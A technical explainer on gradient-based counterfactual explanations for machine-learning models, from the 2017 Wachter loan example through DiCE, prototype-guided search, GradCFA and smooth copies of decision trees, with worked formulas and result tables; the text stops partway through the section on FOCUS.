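# Gradient-based counterfactual explanations that change the input, in rule-based systems, image models and language models

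## What is a counterfactual explanation, and why use gradients to find one?

A counterfactual explanation accounts for one output of a machine-learning model by giving a changed input for which the model would have produced a different output. The usual example is a refused loan. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a hypothetical applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have been offered one on £45,000. This tells the applicant at least part of what the decision depended on, without requiring them to follow the model's computation, which can involve millions of variables in a modern neural network.

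The same form works for models that take images or text as input. If a classifier labels a handwritten digit "four", the counterfactual might be the same image with a stroke added, so that the label becomes "nine". For a film review, it might be the same text with a word or two replaced. Finding such an input is the hard part. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) reviews 39 papers with methods for finding one, and most of the methods use gradients, which are also used to train neural networks.

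### The basic terms

The factual is the original input, here the applicant on £30,000. The target output is what the changed input should produce, here "approved". The counterfactual is the changed input that produces it, here the same applicant on £45,000. Wachter and colleagues hold all other variables constant in their definition, and add that an ideal counterfactual alters the values as little as possible. They describe this with a phrase from philosophy, the "closest possible world".

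Suppose the lender's model uses debt as well as income. It takes the income in thousands of pounds, subtracts 1.5 times the debt in thousands, subtracts a further 27, and approves anyone who scores zero or more. Our applicant has £12,000 of debt and scores −15. With an income of £45,000, the applicant would score zero and be approved.

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the target output for it. A counterfactual of £45,000 is valid and one of £44,000 is not, which anyone who can run the model can check. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets, measures validity for classifiers as the share of a method's counterfactuals that pass this check.

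Proximity is how close the counterfactual lies to the factual under a chosen distance, and sparsity is how few features have changed. Both reward small changes, but *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes methods that minimise the set of changed features from methods that allow broad changes as long as the overall shift stays small. The applicant could get the loan by only paying off £10,000 of debt, or by raising her income to £36,000 and cutting her debt to £6,000. Measured in a straight line, the mixed change is about £8,500, so it is nearer than the £10,000 repayment, though it changes two features instead of one. If the two changes are added together instead, the mixed change comes to £12,000 and the repayment is nearer, so which counterfactual is nearest depends on the chosen distance. When features are continuous, sparsity also depends on what counts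 as a change. *GradCFA* (2026), a gradient-based method, counts a feature as changed only if it has moved by at least a threshold that the user sets.

Plausibility is how well the counterfactual fits the real data of the target class. Suppose the model also uses age and years in work, and that it would approve a 19-year-old with 25 years of employment. That counterfactual is valid, and it may even be close to the factual, but no such person has ever applied for a loan. Furman and colleagues measure plausibility with a second model that estimates how likely a given record is among records of the target class. (Faithfulness is a separate matter: it concerns the fit between the counterfactual and what the model itself has learned, which may differ from the data.)

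Early methods aimed only at validity and proximity. The other requirements came later, partly because the nearest valid input is often unlike real data. Verma and colleagues illustrate the conflict between proximity and realism with two paths across a decision boundary, a short one that leaves the region where real data lie and a longer one that stays inside it.

A valid counterfactual can leave out factors that affect the decision. The £45,000 example doesn't include debt, even though debt affects this model's output. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about discrimination. If the nearest counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

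### The input gradient

The input gradient lists the rate at which the model's score changes as each part of the input changes. Raising the applicant's income by £1,000 while leaving her debt alone increases her score by 1, and raising her debt by £1,000 lowers it by 1.5. The gradient for this applicant is therefore +1 for income and −1.5 for debt, per £1,000.

The slopes also give a direction to move in. Adding £1,000 of income for every £1,500 of debt repaid changes both features in proportion to their slopes, and each such step raises the score by 3.25. The score reaches zero at an income of about £34,600 and a debt of about £5,100. No other approved combination is closer to the starting point in a straight line. This toy model has the same slopes everywhere, so the gradient only has to be computed once. A neural network's slopes differ from place to place, so the search has to take a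 small step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and repeat.

Training a network uses the same kind of calculation. The computer takes a fixed set of data, such as the incomes, debts and known outcomes of thousands of past applicants, and works out how the network's error would change if each weight (an adjustable number in the network) were slightly larger or smaller. It then shifts the weights to reduce the error. In a counterfactual search, the weights stay fixed and the applicant's numbers change. Wachter and colleagues found the two tasks so similar that any routine capable of training the classifier seemed to work equally well for the search. They used Adam, a standard training routine, to minimise a formula that weighs how far the output is from the target against how far the input is from the applicant's original numbers.

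Trying changes until one works is fine for two features, but it becomes impractical with more, partly because a yes-or-no answer carries very little information. The lender refuses at both £31,000 and £44,000, although the underlying score rises from −14 to −1. *CounterFlowNet* (2026), which ranks candidate counterfactuals with a reward, scores validity on a continuous scale for this reason. The number of inputs matters even more. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels consists of 120,000 numbers, so nudging each one in turn and rerunning the model would take 120,000 runs to obtain one set of slopes. Backpropagation, which computes gradients by working backwards from the output, obtains all the slopes with roughly the computation of a few runs.

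Using gradients requires access to the model. Verma and colleagues sort methods by whether they require the complete internals of the model, its gradients, or only its predictions. Computing a gradient directly requires the model's weights and a differentiable path from the output back to the input, meaning that every operation on the way has a usable slope. A web service that returns only "approved" or "refused" provides neither. The title of the 2017 article refers to explanations without opening the black box. This is accurate for the applicant, who doesn't need to see the model's internals, but whoever computes the explanation by backpropagation needs access to them.

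Many models lack a usable gradient, even for someone who has all the weights. A decision tree that tests whether income is at least £45,000 returns the same result at £31,000 as at £44,000, so its slope is zero at both, and its output jumps at the threshold. Text inputs pose a similar problem because no word lies a tenth of the way from "good" to "bad". Gradient methods handle both cases by relaxation, which replaces the yes-or-no step, or the choice among separate words, with a smooth function that has a usable gradient.

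### From expert systems to the 2017 proposal

Programs could explain their decisions long before gradients were used to find counterfactual explanations. MYCIN, a 1970s system for diagnosing infectious diseases, used several hundred if-then rules that its builders had drawn up with medical experts. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and lay users would more readily accept such a program if it could explain its actions. In a session reproduced in MIT lecture slides, a user asked why MYCIN had not identified an organism as Neisseria, a genus of bacteria. The program replied that rule 9 could have led to that conclusion, but the rule required a coccus (a round bacterium) and this organism was not one.

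Rule 9 requires the organism to be a coccus and to be gram-negative, which is one of the two results of a standard staining test. If both conditions hold, the rule gives "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" for Neisseria. The .8 is a certainty factor. *Details of the Consultation System*, a chapter on MYCIN's design, describes a certainty factor as a number from −1 to +1 that modifies the strength of an inference.

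Wachter and colleagues restate the rule as a counterfactual: if the stain had been positive, or the shape something other than a coccus, the program would not have been confident that the organism was Neisseria. (They wrote "negative" instead of "positive", evidently by mistake, since the rule requires a gram-negative organism and they refer to gram-positive ones in their footnote.) They acknowledge in the footnote that the two statements are not quite equivalent, because MYCIN might still identify an organism as Neisseria when it fails rule 9.

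A larger difference is how far back each explanation can go. MYCIN relied on a person to look through the microscope and supply the stain and shape. If a program also identified these from the image, the old kind of explanation would still stop at "gram-negative", whereas a counterfactual could show a similar image that leads to another diagnosis.

The closest forerunner in machine learning is *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014), which explains why a classifier marked a web page as unsuitable for advertisements. It defines an explanation as a set of words in the document such that removing all of them changes the class, but removing only some does not. For one page with adult content, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" fits because such sites open with notices that welcome visitors and ask them to confirm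 their age. These explanations often contained about a dozen words, out of vocabularies of tens of thousands or more.

Their search uses no gradient. It removes words one at a time to find the removal that lowers the classifier's score the most, then tries removing other words along with that one, and continues until the class flips. At the end it checks whether removing a smaller set of words would also flip the class.

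Researchers disagree about whether this method works beyond documents. Wachter and colleagues credited Martens and Provost with the most closely related work in machine learning, but held that the method would not easily extend to continuous variables such as income, or even to adding words. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020), Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han call that a mistake (Provost also co-wrote the earlier paper with Martens). Instead of deleting a word, they set a feature to a predetermined value, such as the population average, and keep the rest of the definition. This does allow the method to handle other types of data. But in their example of a refused loan, the explanation is, in effect, that the system denied credit because the applicant's income was below average. The applicant learns that an average income would have been enough, but not whether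 a lower one would have been. To find a figure like £45,000, a method has to search over possible incomes, and a gradient is very useful for that search.

The 2017 proposal also had a legal purpose. Wachter and colleagues argued that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation contained no binding right to an explanation, but that companies should offer counterfactuals anyway, to help people understand a decision, contest it or change the next one. The law has since moved some way towards counterfactuals. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises its judgment about a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of a credit rating. It says that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated decision was made, and that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell them how far a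 variation in their data would have led to a different result. The court did not require companies to supply counterfactuals, but it ruled that handing over the algorithm is not a sufficient explanation.

### Saliency maps, causes and activations

Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that the model is sensitive to, also use gradients, and researchers sometimes call them counterfactual explanations. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes the gradient of a class score, such as the score for "cat", with respect to the feature maps in a late layer of an image network. Feature maps are grids of numbers that record where the network has detected various patterns. The method averages the gradient over each map to get a weight, adds up the weighted maps, and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heat map of the evidence for "cat". For its "counterfactual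 explanations", it flips the sign of the gradient, so that the map marks the regions that count against "cat". In a photograph of a cat and a dog, those regions would probably cover the dog. According to the paper, removing what is in them would make the model more confident of "cat". But the method never produces the altered photograph, so it doesn't specify what should replace the dog or run the network on the result.

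That last step matters because changing the feature with the most influence on the score may not change the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a system with three features, each either 1 or 0. Its score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, and it decides "yes" when the score is at least 1. With all three features at 1, the score is 22. SHAP, a popular technique for dividing a prediction among the features, gives them weights of 6, 6 and 10, so A₃ appears the most important. The input gradient has values of 11, 11 and 20, so a saliency map built on it would also put A₃ first. But setting A₃ to 0 leaves a score of 2, which is still a "yes". The decision changes only when A₁ and A₂ are both 0. A counterfactual method may start from the gradient, but it must then produce an input that the system decides differently.

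The loan example describes what the model would have returned, whereas a causal counterfactual describes what would have happened in the world. Wachter and colleagues say explicitly that statements like the one in the loan example describe what a decision-maker believes, which need not reflect reality. Their example is someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. It is correct to say that this trust depends on the person's birthday, even if astrology is false. Questions about the model are also much easier to answer, since one can change the input and run the model again. But the answer can mislead a person who treats it as advice. To earn £45,000, the applicant may have to change jobs, and if the model also uses time with the current employer, two of its inputs would change instead of the one changed in the counterfactual. Verma and colleagues note that such advice also assumes the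 lender will still be using the same model when she applies again.

In this report, a counterfactual is always an input. Researchers can also intervene on a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, by overwriting some of them partway through a run and letting the remaining layers continue. This may flip the output and can reveal a good deal about how the network works, but there may be no photograph or loan application that would produce the altered activations.

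Methods that search the hidden code of a generator also return counterfactuals. A generator is a second network that turns a short list of numbers, the code, into an image or a record. The search adjusts this code and leaves the classifier under study unchanged. The generator decodes the adjusted code into a full image, which the classifier receives as an ordinary input, so anyone can check the counterfactual's validity by running the classifier on it.

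## How does gradient descent find the nearest changed input?

Gradient descent takes repeated small steps that reduce some quantity. For counterfactuals, that quantity has to be small when an input is both valid and close to the factual. Wachter and colleagues proposed this one:

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the factual, x′ is the candidate counterfactual, f(x′) is the model's output for the candidate, and y′ is the target output. The first term is the squared gap between the output and the target, and d is the candidate's distance from the factual. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily the gap counts relative to the distance.

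The "max over λ" forces the gap to close. If any gap remained, raising λ would increase the total without limit. Only candidates with no gap keep the total finite, and the minimum then selects the closest of them. A computer can't use an infinite λ, so the actual search is a loop:

1. Pick a starting value for x′ and a modest λ.
2. Compute the gradient of the whole formula with respect to x′, move x′ a small step downhill, and repeat until it settles.
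3. If the output is still too far from the target, raise λ and go back to step 2.
4. Start again from other random values of x′ and keep the best result.

Step 2 needs f to have a usable slope, so the loop doesn't work on a decision tree unless someone smooths the tree first.

### An example with two features

Suppose a model has two features, a and b, and the output f = sigmoid(0.8a + 0.4b − 2). The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. The factual input is (1, 1), which gives an output of 0.31, and the target output is 0.5.

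Suppose that d is the squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squares of the changes. If the search starts at the factual, the distance term is flat there, and only the gap has a slope. It pulls a upwards twice as hard as b, because the weight on a is twice as large. As the candidate moves away, the distance term pulls it back more and more strongly, and it settles where the two pulls balance. That point depends on λ:

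| λ | Where the candidate settles | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.03, 1.02) | 0.317 |
| 10 | (1.25, 1.12) | 0.366 |
| 100 | (1.67, 1.33) | 0.467 |
| 1,000 | (1.78, 1.39) | 0.496 |

The candidate approaches (1.8, 1.4), which is the closest point to the original input, by straight-line distance, where the output is 0.5. It never reaches that point exactly, so the loop stops when the candidate is close enough.

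With the Manhattan distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes without squaring them, the answer is (2, 1) instead. The output there is also 0.5, but b hasn't changed. (2, 1) is slightly further away than the other point in a straight line (1 against about 0.89), but closer in Manhattan distance (1 against 1.2).

The two distances differ in how the penalty grows as a feature changes. When the changes are squared, the first small change to a feature adds almost no penalty, and each further one adds more. Eventually, a further change to *a* adds more penalty than a first change to *b*, so the search changes both, even though *a* affects the score more. Under the Manhattan distance, every unit of change adds the same penalty. Changing *a* by one unit raises the score by 0.8, while changing *b* by one unit raises it by only 0.4, so the search changes only *a*. The gradients show this too.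 Where *a* settles, the gap's gradient with respect to *a* has a magnitude of exactly 1, which balances the distance's constant gradient. The gap's gradient with respect to *b* is half as large, so *b* stays where it was.

### What distance did to five law students

Wachter and colleagues tested the search on data about US law students. They trained a small neural network to predict a student's first-year average grade from three inputs: grade-point average (GPA) before law school, entrance exam (LSAT) score, and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They chose this dataset partly because models trained on it are known to pick up a bias against black students. The article describes a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and 941 weights, but with three inputs, two such layers would give 521 weights and three would give 941. For each student, they asked what would have to change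 for the network to predict an average grade.

Each cell below gives exam score, GPA and race, in that order.

| Student | Factual | Plain squared distance | Same, with race clamped | Rescaled Manhattan distance, with race clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.0, 3.1, 0 | 39.0, 3.0, 0.3 | 38.4, 1.5, 0 | 34.0, 3.1, 0 |
| 2 | 48.0, 3.7, 0 | 47.9, 3.5, 0.9 | 45.9, −1.6, 0 | 32.4, 3.7, 0 |
| 3 | 28.0, 3.3, 1 | 28.1, 3.5, −0.3 | 28.9, 5.3, 0 | 33.5, 3.3, 0 |
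| 4 | 28.5, 2.4, 1 | 28.6, 2.6, −0.4 | 29.4, 4.8, 0 | 35.8, 2.4, 0 |
| 5 | 18.3, 2.7, 0 | 18.4, 2.9, −1.0 | 20.6, 8.4, 0 | 34.9, 2.7, 0 |

The first search gave student 5 a race of −1.0 and student 2 a race of 0.9, which are meaningless values. This could happen because the network accepts any number for race, its third input, and the formula doesn't exclude such values. Capping race between 0 and 1 would still allow 0.3, so Wachter and colleagues clamped it by holding race at one permitted value at a time and letting the search change only the other two features.

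With race clamped, the search changed GPA absurdly, to 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another, although US averages normally run from 0 to 4. The plain distance treats one point of GPA as the same size of change as one point on the exam. To fix this, they rescaled the distance by dividing each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. For five incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £200,000, the median is £30,000. The incomes differ from it by £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £170,000, and the median of those differences, £10,000, is the MAD. The more usual standard deviation is about £69,000, almost entirely because of the £200,000 income.

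With squared changes, rescaling brought every GPA back into a sensible range but still moved each one by 0.1 or 0.2. Also switching to the Manhattan distance left all five GPAs unchanged, which made the explanations short enough to read aloud. For example, student 1 would have an average prediction with an exam score of 34.0. Student 3, who is black, would need a score of 33.5 and would also have to be white. The search changed race for both black students and for none of the white ones, so the network's predictions depended on race.

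The second experiment used medical records of women of Pima heritage. A similar network took eight measurements, such as age and body mass index, and returned a risk of diabetes between 0 and 1. Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would give each woman a risk of 0.5. They used the rescaled Manhattan distance and kept every feature within the range seen in the training data. For two of the three women in their examples, a different insulin level was enough (154.3 for one and 169.5 for the other). The third needed a glucose concentration of 158.3 as well as an insulin level of 160.5. The network returned a risk of 0.51 for all three counterfactuals.

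A patient can't change her insulin level without changing other things in her body. Wachter and colleagues deliberately ignored such causal effects. They argued that one use of a counterfactual is to help people spot errors in their data, and a typing error in one field doesn't alter the others. This argument is reasonable for auditing a record, but much less so for giving medical advice.

Their distance also has practical drawbacks. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019), a survey, points out that computing the MAD requires the training data, which an outsider who can see only the model's predictions doesn't have. The MAD is also zero for nearly every yes-or-no feature, because more than half of the records share one value. The distance divides by the MAD, so software has to treat these features differently.

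### Local minima and large values of λ

In the two-feature example, the candidate can settle in only one place. A neural network's output rises and falls irregularly, so the formula can have many dips, called local minima, and the descent stops in whichever one it reaches. Restarting from random points improves the chance of finding a good dip but doesn't guarantee finding the best one. "Nearest counterfactual" therefore usually means the nearest one the search found. Wachter and colleagues saw some benefit in this, because different runs can give alternative explanations for the same decision.

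Raising λ also makes the minimum harder to reach. With λ at 1,000 in the two-feature example, the formula curves about 50 times as sharply across the decision boundary as along it. Long steps overshoot the boundary, while short ones take a long time to move along it to the nearest point. In *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019), Russell, who co-wrote the 2017 proposal, calls stability a major concern with this approach. For linear models with a weighted Manhattan distance, he replaces the descent with a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly. This removes λ and the local minima, but it doesn't extend to ordinary neural networks.

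Choosing the weight is also slow. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, timed a similar search on images of handwritten digits. It took an average of 13 seconds and more than 5,000 gradient steps per image. Most of that time was spent finding a weight large enough to change the class but small enough to keep the result sparse.

### Keeping the counterfactual realistic

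The 2017 formula uses real data only to scale the distance, so on photographs it can return adversarial examples, with changes that a person can barely see. For a similar problem in tabular data, Van Looveren and Klaise give the example of a house that a model values at under £500,000. Adding bedrooms in the input raises the valuation above £500,000, but the house still has the floor area of a cheaper one. It resembles houses in general, but not the houses that actually sell for more than £500,000.

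One remedy is to restrict what the search may change. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) allow it only to add things. They call the additions pertinent negatives, a term from medicine. A doctor would probably diagnose flu in a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, partly because the patient has no chills and isn't coughing up sputum. If those symptoms were also present, the diagnosis would probably be pneumonia. Similarly, an image is a 4 partly because it has no line across the top, since adding that line would make it a 9.

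To find the addition δ (delta), the method minimises:

c · max(s₀ − s₁, −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

In the first term, s₀ is the score of the original class on the changed input and s₁ is the highest score of any other class. The term falls until another class leads by κ (kappa), and a larger lead doesn't lower it further. The weight c has the same role as λ. The next two terms are the Manhattan and squared distances. The last term uses an autoencoder (AE), a network trained to compress an image into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on real digits rebuilds digits well but other scribbles badly, so the rebuilding error roughly measures how unlike a digit the candidate is.

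The method runs nine searches of 1,000 steps each, starting with c at 0.1. If a search doesn't change the class, the next one uses a c ten times as large; otherwise, the next one tries to refine c. The method keeps the smallest change that worked. At every step, it also shrinks each pixel's change by β and sets any change smaller than β to exactly zero. This shrinking matters for keeping most pixels unchanged, because ordinary gradient steps with a Manhattan distance tend to move a pixel's change back and forth around zero without reaching it.

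Every addition that Dhurandhar and colleagues tested changed the class. The autoencoder made the added strokes, such as the line that turns a 4 into a 9, thicker and easier to recognise. The researchers also trained a network to rate the risk of company invoices and showed experts explanations of its ratings for 45 invoices. For one medium-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was that the supplier was not on a list of forbidden parties, and an expert confirmed that the company would have blocked the invoice if the supplier had been on the list. The experts accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, but no other method in the comparison produced any, so there is no other result to compare this figure with. The figure also measures whether the explanations looked right to the experts, not whether they describe the network.

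The difference matters more in their third test, on brain scans. The network distinguished autistic people from others with only 61% accuracy, on two groups of almost equal size. Dhurandhar and colleagues considered it a success that the explanations for ten people matched earlier findings about autism. But a network that is wrong almost two times in five may well rely on something else.

Van Looveren and Klaise found that the autoencoder term can allow a counterfactual that still looks like the original digit. The autoencoder was trained on all ten digits, so it accepts anything that looks like one of them. In one of their examples, the search made a few small changes to a 5, and the classifier classified it as a 3. The image still looked like a 5 to a person, and the autoencoder reconstructed it as a 5.

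They therefore added a term that pulls the candidate towards a typical member of the new class:

θ‖ENC(x + δ) − proto‖₂²

ENC, the first half of the autoencoder, turns an image into a short code. The method labels a sample of the training images with the classifier. For each class other than the factual's, it averages the codes of the five images in that class whose codes are closest to the factual's. It uses the nearest of these averages as the prototype. Without an autoencoder, it can use a nearby training record of another class as the prototype, which suits tabular data.

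The comparison used 1,500 counterfactuals for each version. The realism score uses two autoencoders, one trained only on the new class and the other only on the original class. It is the first autoencoder's error on the counterfactual divided by the second's. A ratio under 1 means the counterfactual looks more like the new class than the original one.

| Terms besides the distance | Seconds | Gradient steps | Realism ratio (lower is better) |
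|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 13.1 | 5,158 | 1.56 |
| Classifier, autoencoder | 8.4 | 2,380 | 1.36 |
| Classifier, prototype | 3.1 | 835 | 1.16 |
| Classifier, autoencoder, prototype | 2.3 | 497 | 1.21 |
| Prototype only | 1.9 | 777 | 1.10 |

The prototype made the search much faster and the counterfactuals much more realistic. Still, none of the average ratios for the digits was below 1, so even the best digits kept much of their original character. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, the ratio fell from 2.07 to 0.94. In both cases the more realistic counterfactuals were less sparse, which makes sense because if the largest radius among a set of cell nuclei goes up, the average radius should usually go up too.

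For the version in the last row of the table, Van Looveren and Klaise removed the classifier's term to help people who can't compute its gradient. Estimating the gradient by nudging each pixel up and down takes 1,568 runs of the classifier for every step on a 28 by 28 image, whereas the prototype version needs only one run to check the class. But without that term, the classifier is used only to label the data at the start and to check when the class has changed. The encoder and the average of some real images set the direction of the changes. The result is valid and may look excellent, but the changed pixels reflect the data more than the classifier.

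Shao and Kersting (2022), in *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models*, replace the long search with two steps. The first changes the class and the second makes the result more realistic:

u = x + ε₁ · ∂(log S(x | y′) − log S(x | y))/∂x

x′ = u + ε₂ · ∂S(u)/∂u

S(x | y′) is the probability density of the input x within the target class y′, or roughly how common such inputs are there. The original class is y. The first step moves towards inputs that are more typical of the target class than of the original one. The second moves towards inputs that are common overall. The step lengths ε₁ and ε₂ are fixed.

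Shao and Kersting computed these densities, which an autoencoder can't supply, with a sum-product network. This network builds a complicated distribution by mixing simple ones (the sums) and multiplying them (the products). Its structure allows exact, fast computation of an input's density, and therefore of the density's gradient. In their experiments, the same network was also the classifier. Explaining an ordinary neural network would require training a sum-product network alongside it as a surrogate for the density, which they describe but didn't test.

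Their two-step method was between three and seven times as fast as their version of the 2017 search, and its counterfactuals had a higher density on all four datasets, but its validity was lower. The 2017 search, whose slow loop over λ continues until the output changes, reached the target class every time. The two-step method reached it for at least 98% of the inputs on three datasets but for only 71% of the digits. A fixed step may fall short of the boundary, and since the second step moves towards common inputs of any class, it may also lead back across the boundary.

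### Asking for several counterfactuals

A single counterfactual may ask for something the applicant can't do. Random restarts can produce others, but several runs often end in the same dip. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), the method that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) describe in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, searches for k counterfactuals at the same time and rewards them for being different from each other. It minimises:

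(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first two terms are the familiar ones, averaged over the counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ. The new term is the determinant of a table K, whose entry for each pair of counterfactuals is 1/(1 + the distance between them). With two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 minus the square of that entry. If they are identical, the entry is 1 and the determinant is 0. At a distance of 1 the determinant is 0.75, and at a distance of 3 it is about 0.94. The reward for moving apart therefore grows quickly at first and soon levels off, which stops the counterfactuals from moving apart indefinitely.

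Mothilal and colleagues also changed the loss. Measuring the gap to an output of 1, or complete certainty, changes people's data much more than necessary, since an approval only needs an output above 0.5. For an approval, they use max(0, 1 − logit), where the logit is the score before the sigmoid function. This loss reaches zero at an output of about 0.73 and stays there for higher outputs. DiCE handles sparsity after the search, rather than in the formula, by restoring continuous features that changed only slightly to their original values, one by one, for as long as the class doesn't flip back.

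In tests on 500 people from each of four datasets, covering income, bail and two kinds of credit, DiCE had to produce up to ten counterfactuals per person. Nearly all were valid and distinct. When random restarts were used instead on the bail data, most of the ten were duplicates or invalid. DiCE's diverse sets were further from the original input, as expected, because only one point can be the nearest.

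Later results are more mixed. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) ran DiCE with its default settings and found that all of its counterfactuals were valid on two credit datasets, but that the share ranged from 68% to 99% on hospital triage records. DiCE is still a standard point of comparison, for instance in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026).

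Mothilal and colleagues tested whether a set of counterfactuals helps people predict what a model will do, using a simple rule in place of human subjects. The rule gives any new case the label of the closest example, with the factual and its counterfactuals as the only examples. With at most ten counterfactuals, it matched the model's decisions near the factual about as well as LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to 5,000 samples. This is encouraging, although real users may not reason this way.

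Only some of the counterfactuals were useful as advice. For one person on a low income, they included getting an advanced degree and, less helpfully, getting married. The model had probably learned that married people in the data earn more. In the bail data, one counterfactual changed the defendant's race. Neither marriage nor a change of race is something to recommend to anyone, but both counterfactuals would help a developer who wants to know what the model has learned.

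### Features that are categories

Clamping works for a single yes-or-no feature, though it takes two searches instead of one. Ten such features would take 1,024 searches, one for each combination. DiCE avoids this with a relaxation that gives each category its own number between 0 and 1, so "rents", "owns" and "lives rent-free" become three separate inputs. It adds a large penalty if the three numbers don't sum to 1. The search can then move gradually from one category to another, and at the end DiCE picks the category with the largest number.

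Shao and Kersting ran the 2017 search, which lacks the penalty, on German credit data, and it turned a homeowner into someone who both rents and lives rent-free. Their own method kept the sum of the changes across categories close to zero, but it left another applicant 90% in one category and 5% in each of two others. Such a record still needs rounding, which changes the input again and can make the counterfactual invalid, so the software needs to recheck it.

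Measuring the distance between categories is also difficult. DiCE counts any change of category as 1, so going from secondary school to a doctorate counts the same as going from a bachelor's degree to a master's. Van Looveren and Klaise instead use the other features of the people in each category, or the model's predictions, to estimate how different two categories are, and place the categories along a line accordingly. For education, this put the levels in a sensible order. The search moves along the line and rounds to the nearest category before each run of the classifier. These distances are more informative than a flat 1, but they don't measure how hard a change would be, because two categories can contain similar people and still be years of study apart.

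### Putting the terms together

*GradCFA* combines most of these ideas in one formula, with terms for validity, rescaled distance, the number of changed features, the average distance to the nearest real records, diversity, and category values that sum to 1. Users can fix a feature or allow it to move only one way, for example so that age can't decrease. If the formula's total is still too high when the descent settles, the method adds random noise to the changed features and restarts the descent from there. This is a more targeted way out of a local minimum than a new start, because it keeps what the search has already found.

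Sanderson, Mao and Woo, who developed the method, compared it with the 2017 search, DiCE and CARE on a dataset of 690 credit card applications. CARE evolves a population of candidates instead of following a gradient. To calculate the overall score, they subtracted each of the three "lower is better" measures from 1, then averaged the measures.

| Measure | GradCFA | 2017 search | DiCE | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
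| Distance from the factual (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Share of features changed (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Distance from real records (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Diversity (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Model's confidence in the target (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Overall score | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

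GradCFA's counterfactuals are clearly the most realistic of the four by this measure, but its lead in the overall score is less convincing. The 2017 search has no diversity term and looks for the nearest valid point, where the model's confidence is bound to be low. On the other three measures, the 2017 search and GradCFA both average 0.77. Sanderson and colleagues also tuned GradCFA's settings on the same test data they used for the comparison, which tends to inflate a method's scores.

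The noise seems to help, since the overall score falls from 0.81 to 0.73 without it. It is less clear whether the term for the number of changed features helps. A count doesn't change when a feature moves slightly, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no direction. As written, the term can only affect when the method adds noise and which result it keeps. Adding it to the basic formula reduced the share of changed features from 19% to 16%.

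Before GradCFA, the searches by Dhurandhar and colleagues and by Van Looveren and Klaise had worked on ten classes of digits. Sanderson and colleagues still believed that GradCFA was the first counterfactual method for more than two classes, so they saw no other methods to compare it with on their two other datasets, about obesity and fetal health.

Some of the counterfactuals are odd. One refused applicant had a debt of 2.75 (in the dataset's units) and no previous default. All five approved versions of this applicant had a previous default and more debt, between 3.4 and 8.0. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the network learned something inconsistent, or that other features made up for the bad ones. Their follow-up test favours the first explanation, at least for defaults. When they held the previous-default feature fixed and let everything else change, the search failed, and the network's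 average confidence in approval got no higher than 0.37. The network apparently counts a previous default strongly in an applicant's favour.

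## How can gradients explain a system made of rules?

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income is above £30,000 and whose debt is at most £10,000. It refuses an applicant with an income of £28,000 and a debt of £8,000. The output changes only at the two thresholds, so the input gradient is zero at her application, and a gradient search that starts there never moves.

Decision trees consist entirely of such tests. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, and a boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of trees that each focus on the errors of earlier ones. The outputs of these ensembles change in many small steps instead of one large one, but they are still constant between steps. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as among the strongest predictors for many tasks with tabular data.

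### A smooth copy of the rules

FOCUS (Lucic and Haned, 2019) builds a smooth copy of the trained model and follows the copy's gradient. The original model stays unchanged and still makes the decisions.

Written as a tree, the lender's rule tests income first and then tests the debt of those who pass. The tree has three leaves (end points), and each applicant lands in exactly one. In the copy, each test returns a share between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no:

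share passing the income test = sigmoid(σ(income − 30))

share passing the debt test = sigmoid(σ(10 − debt))

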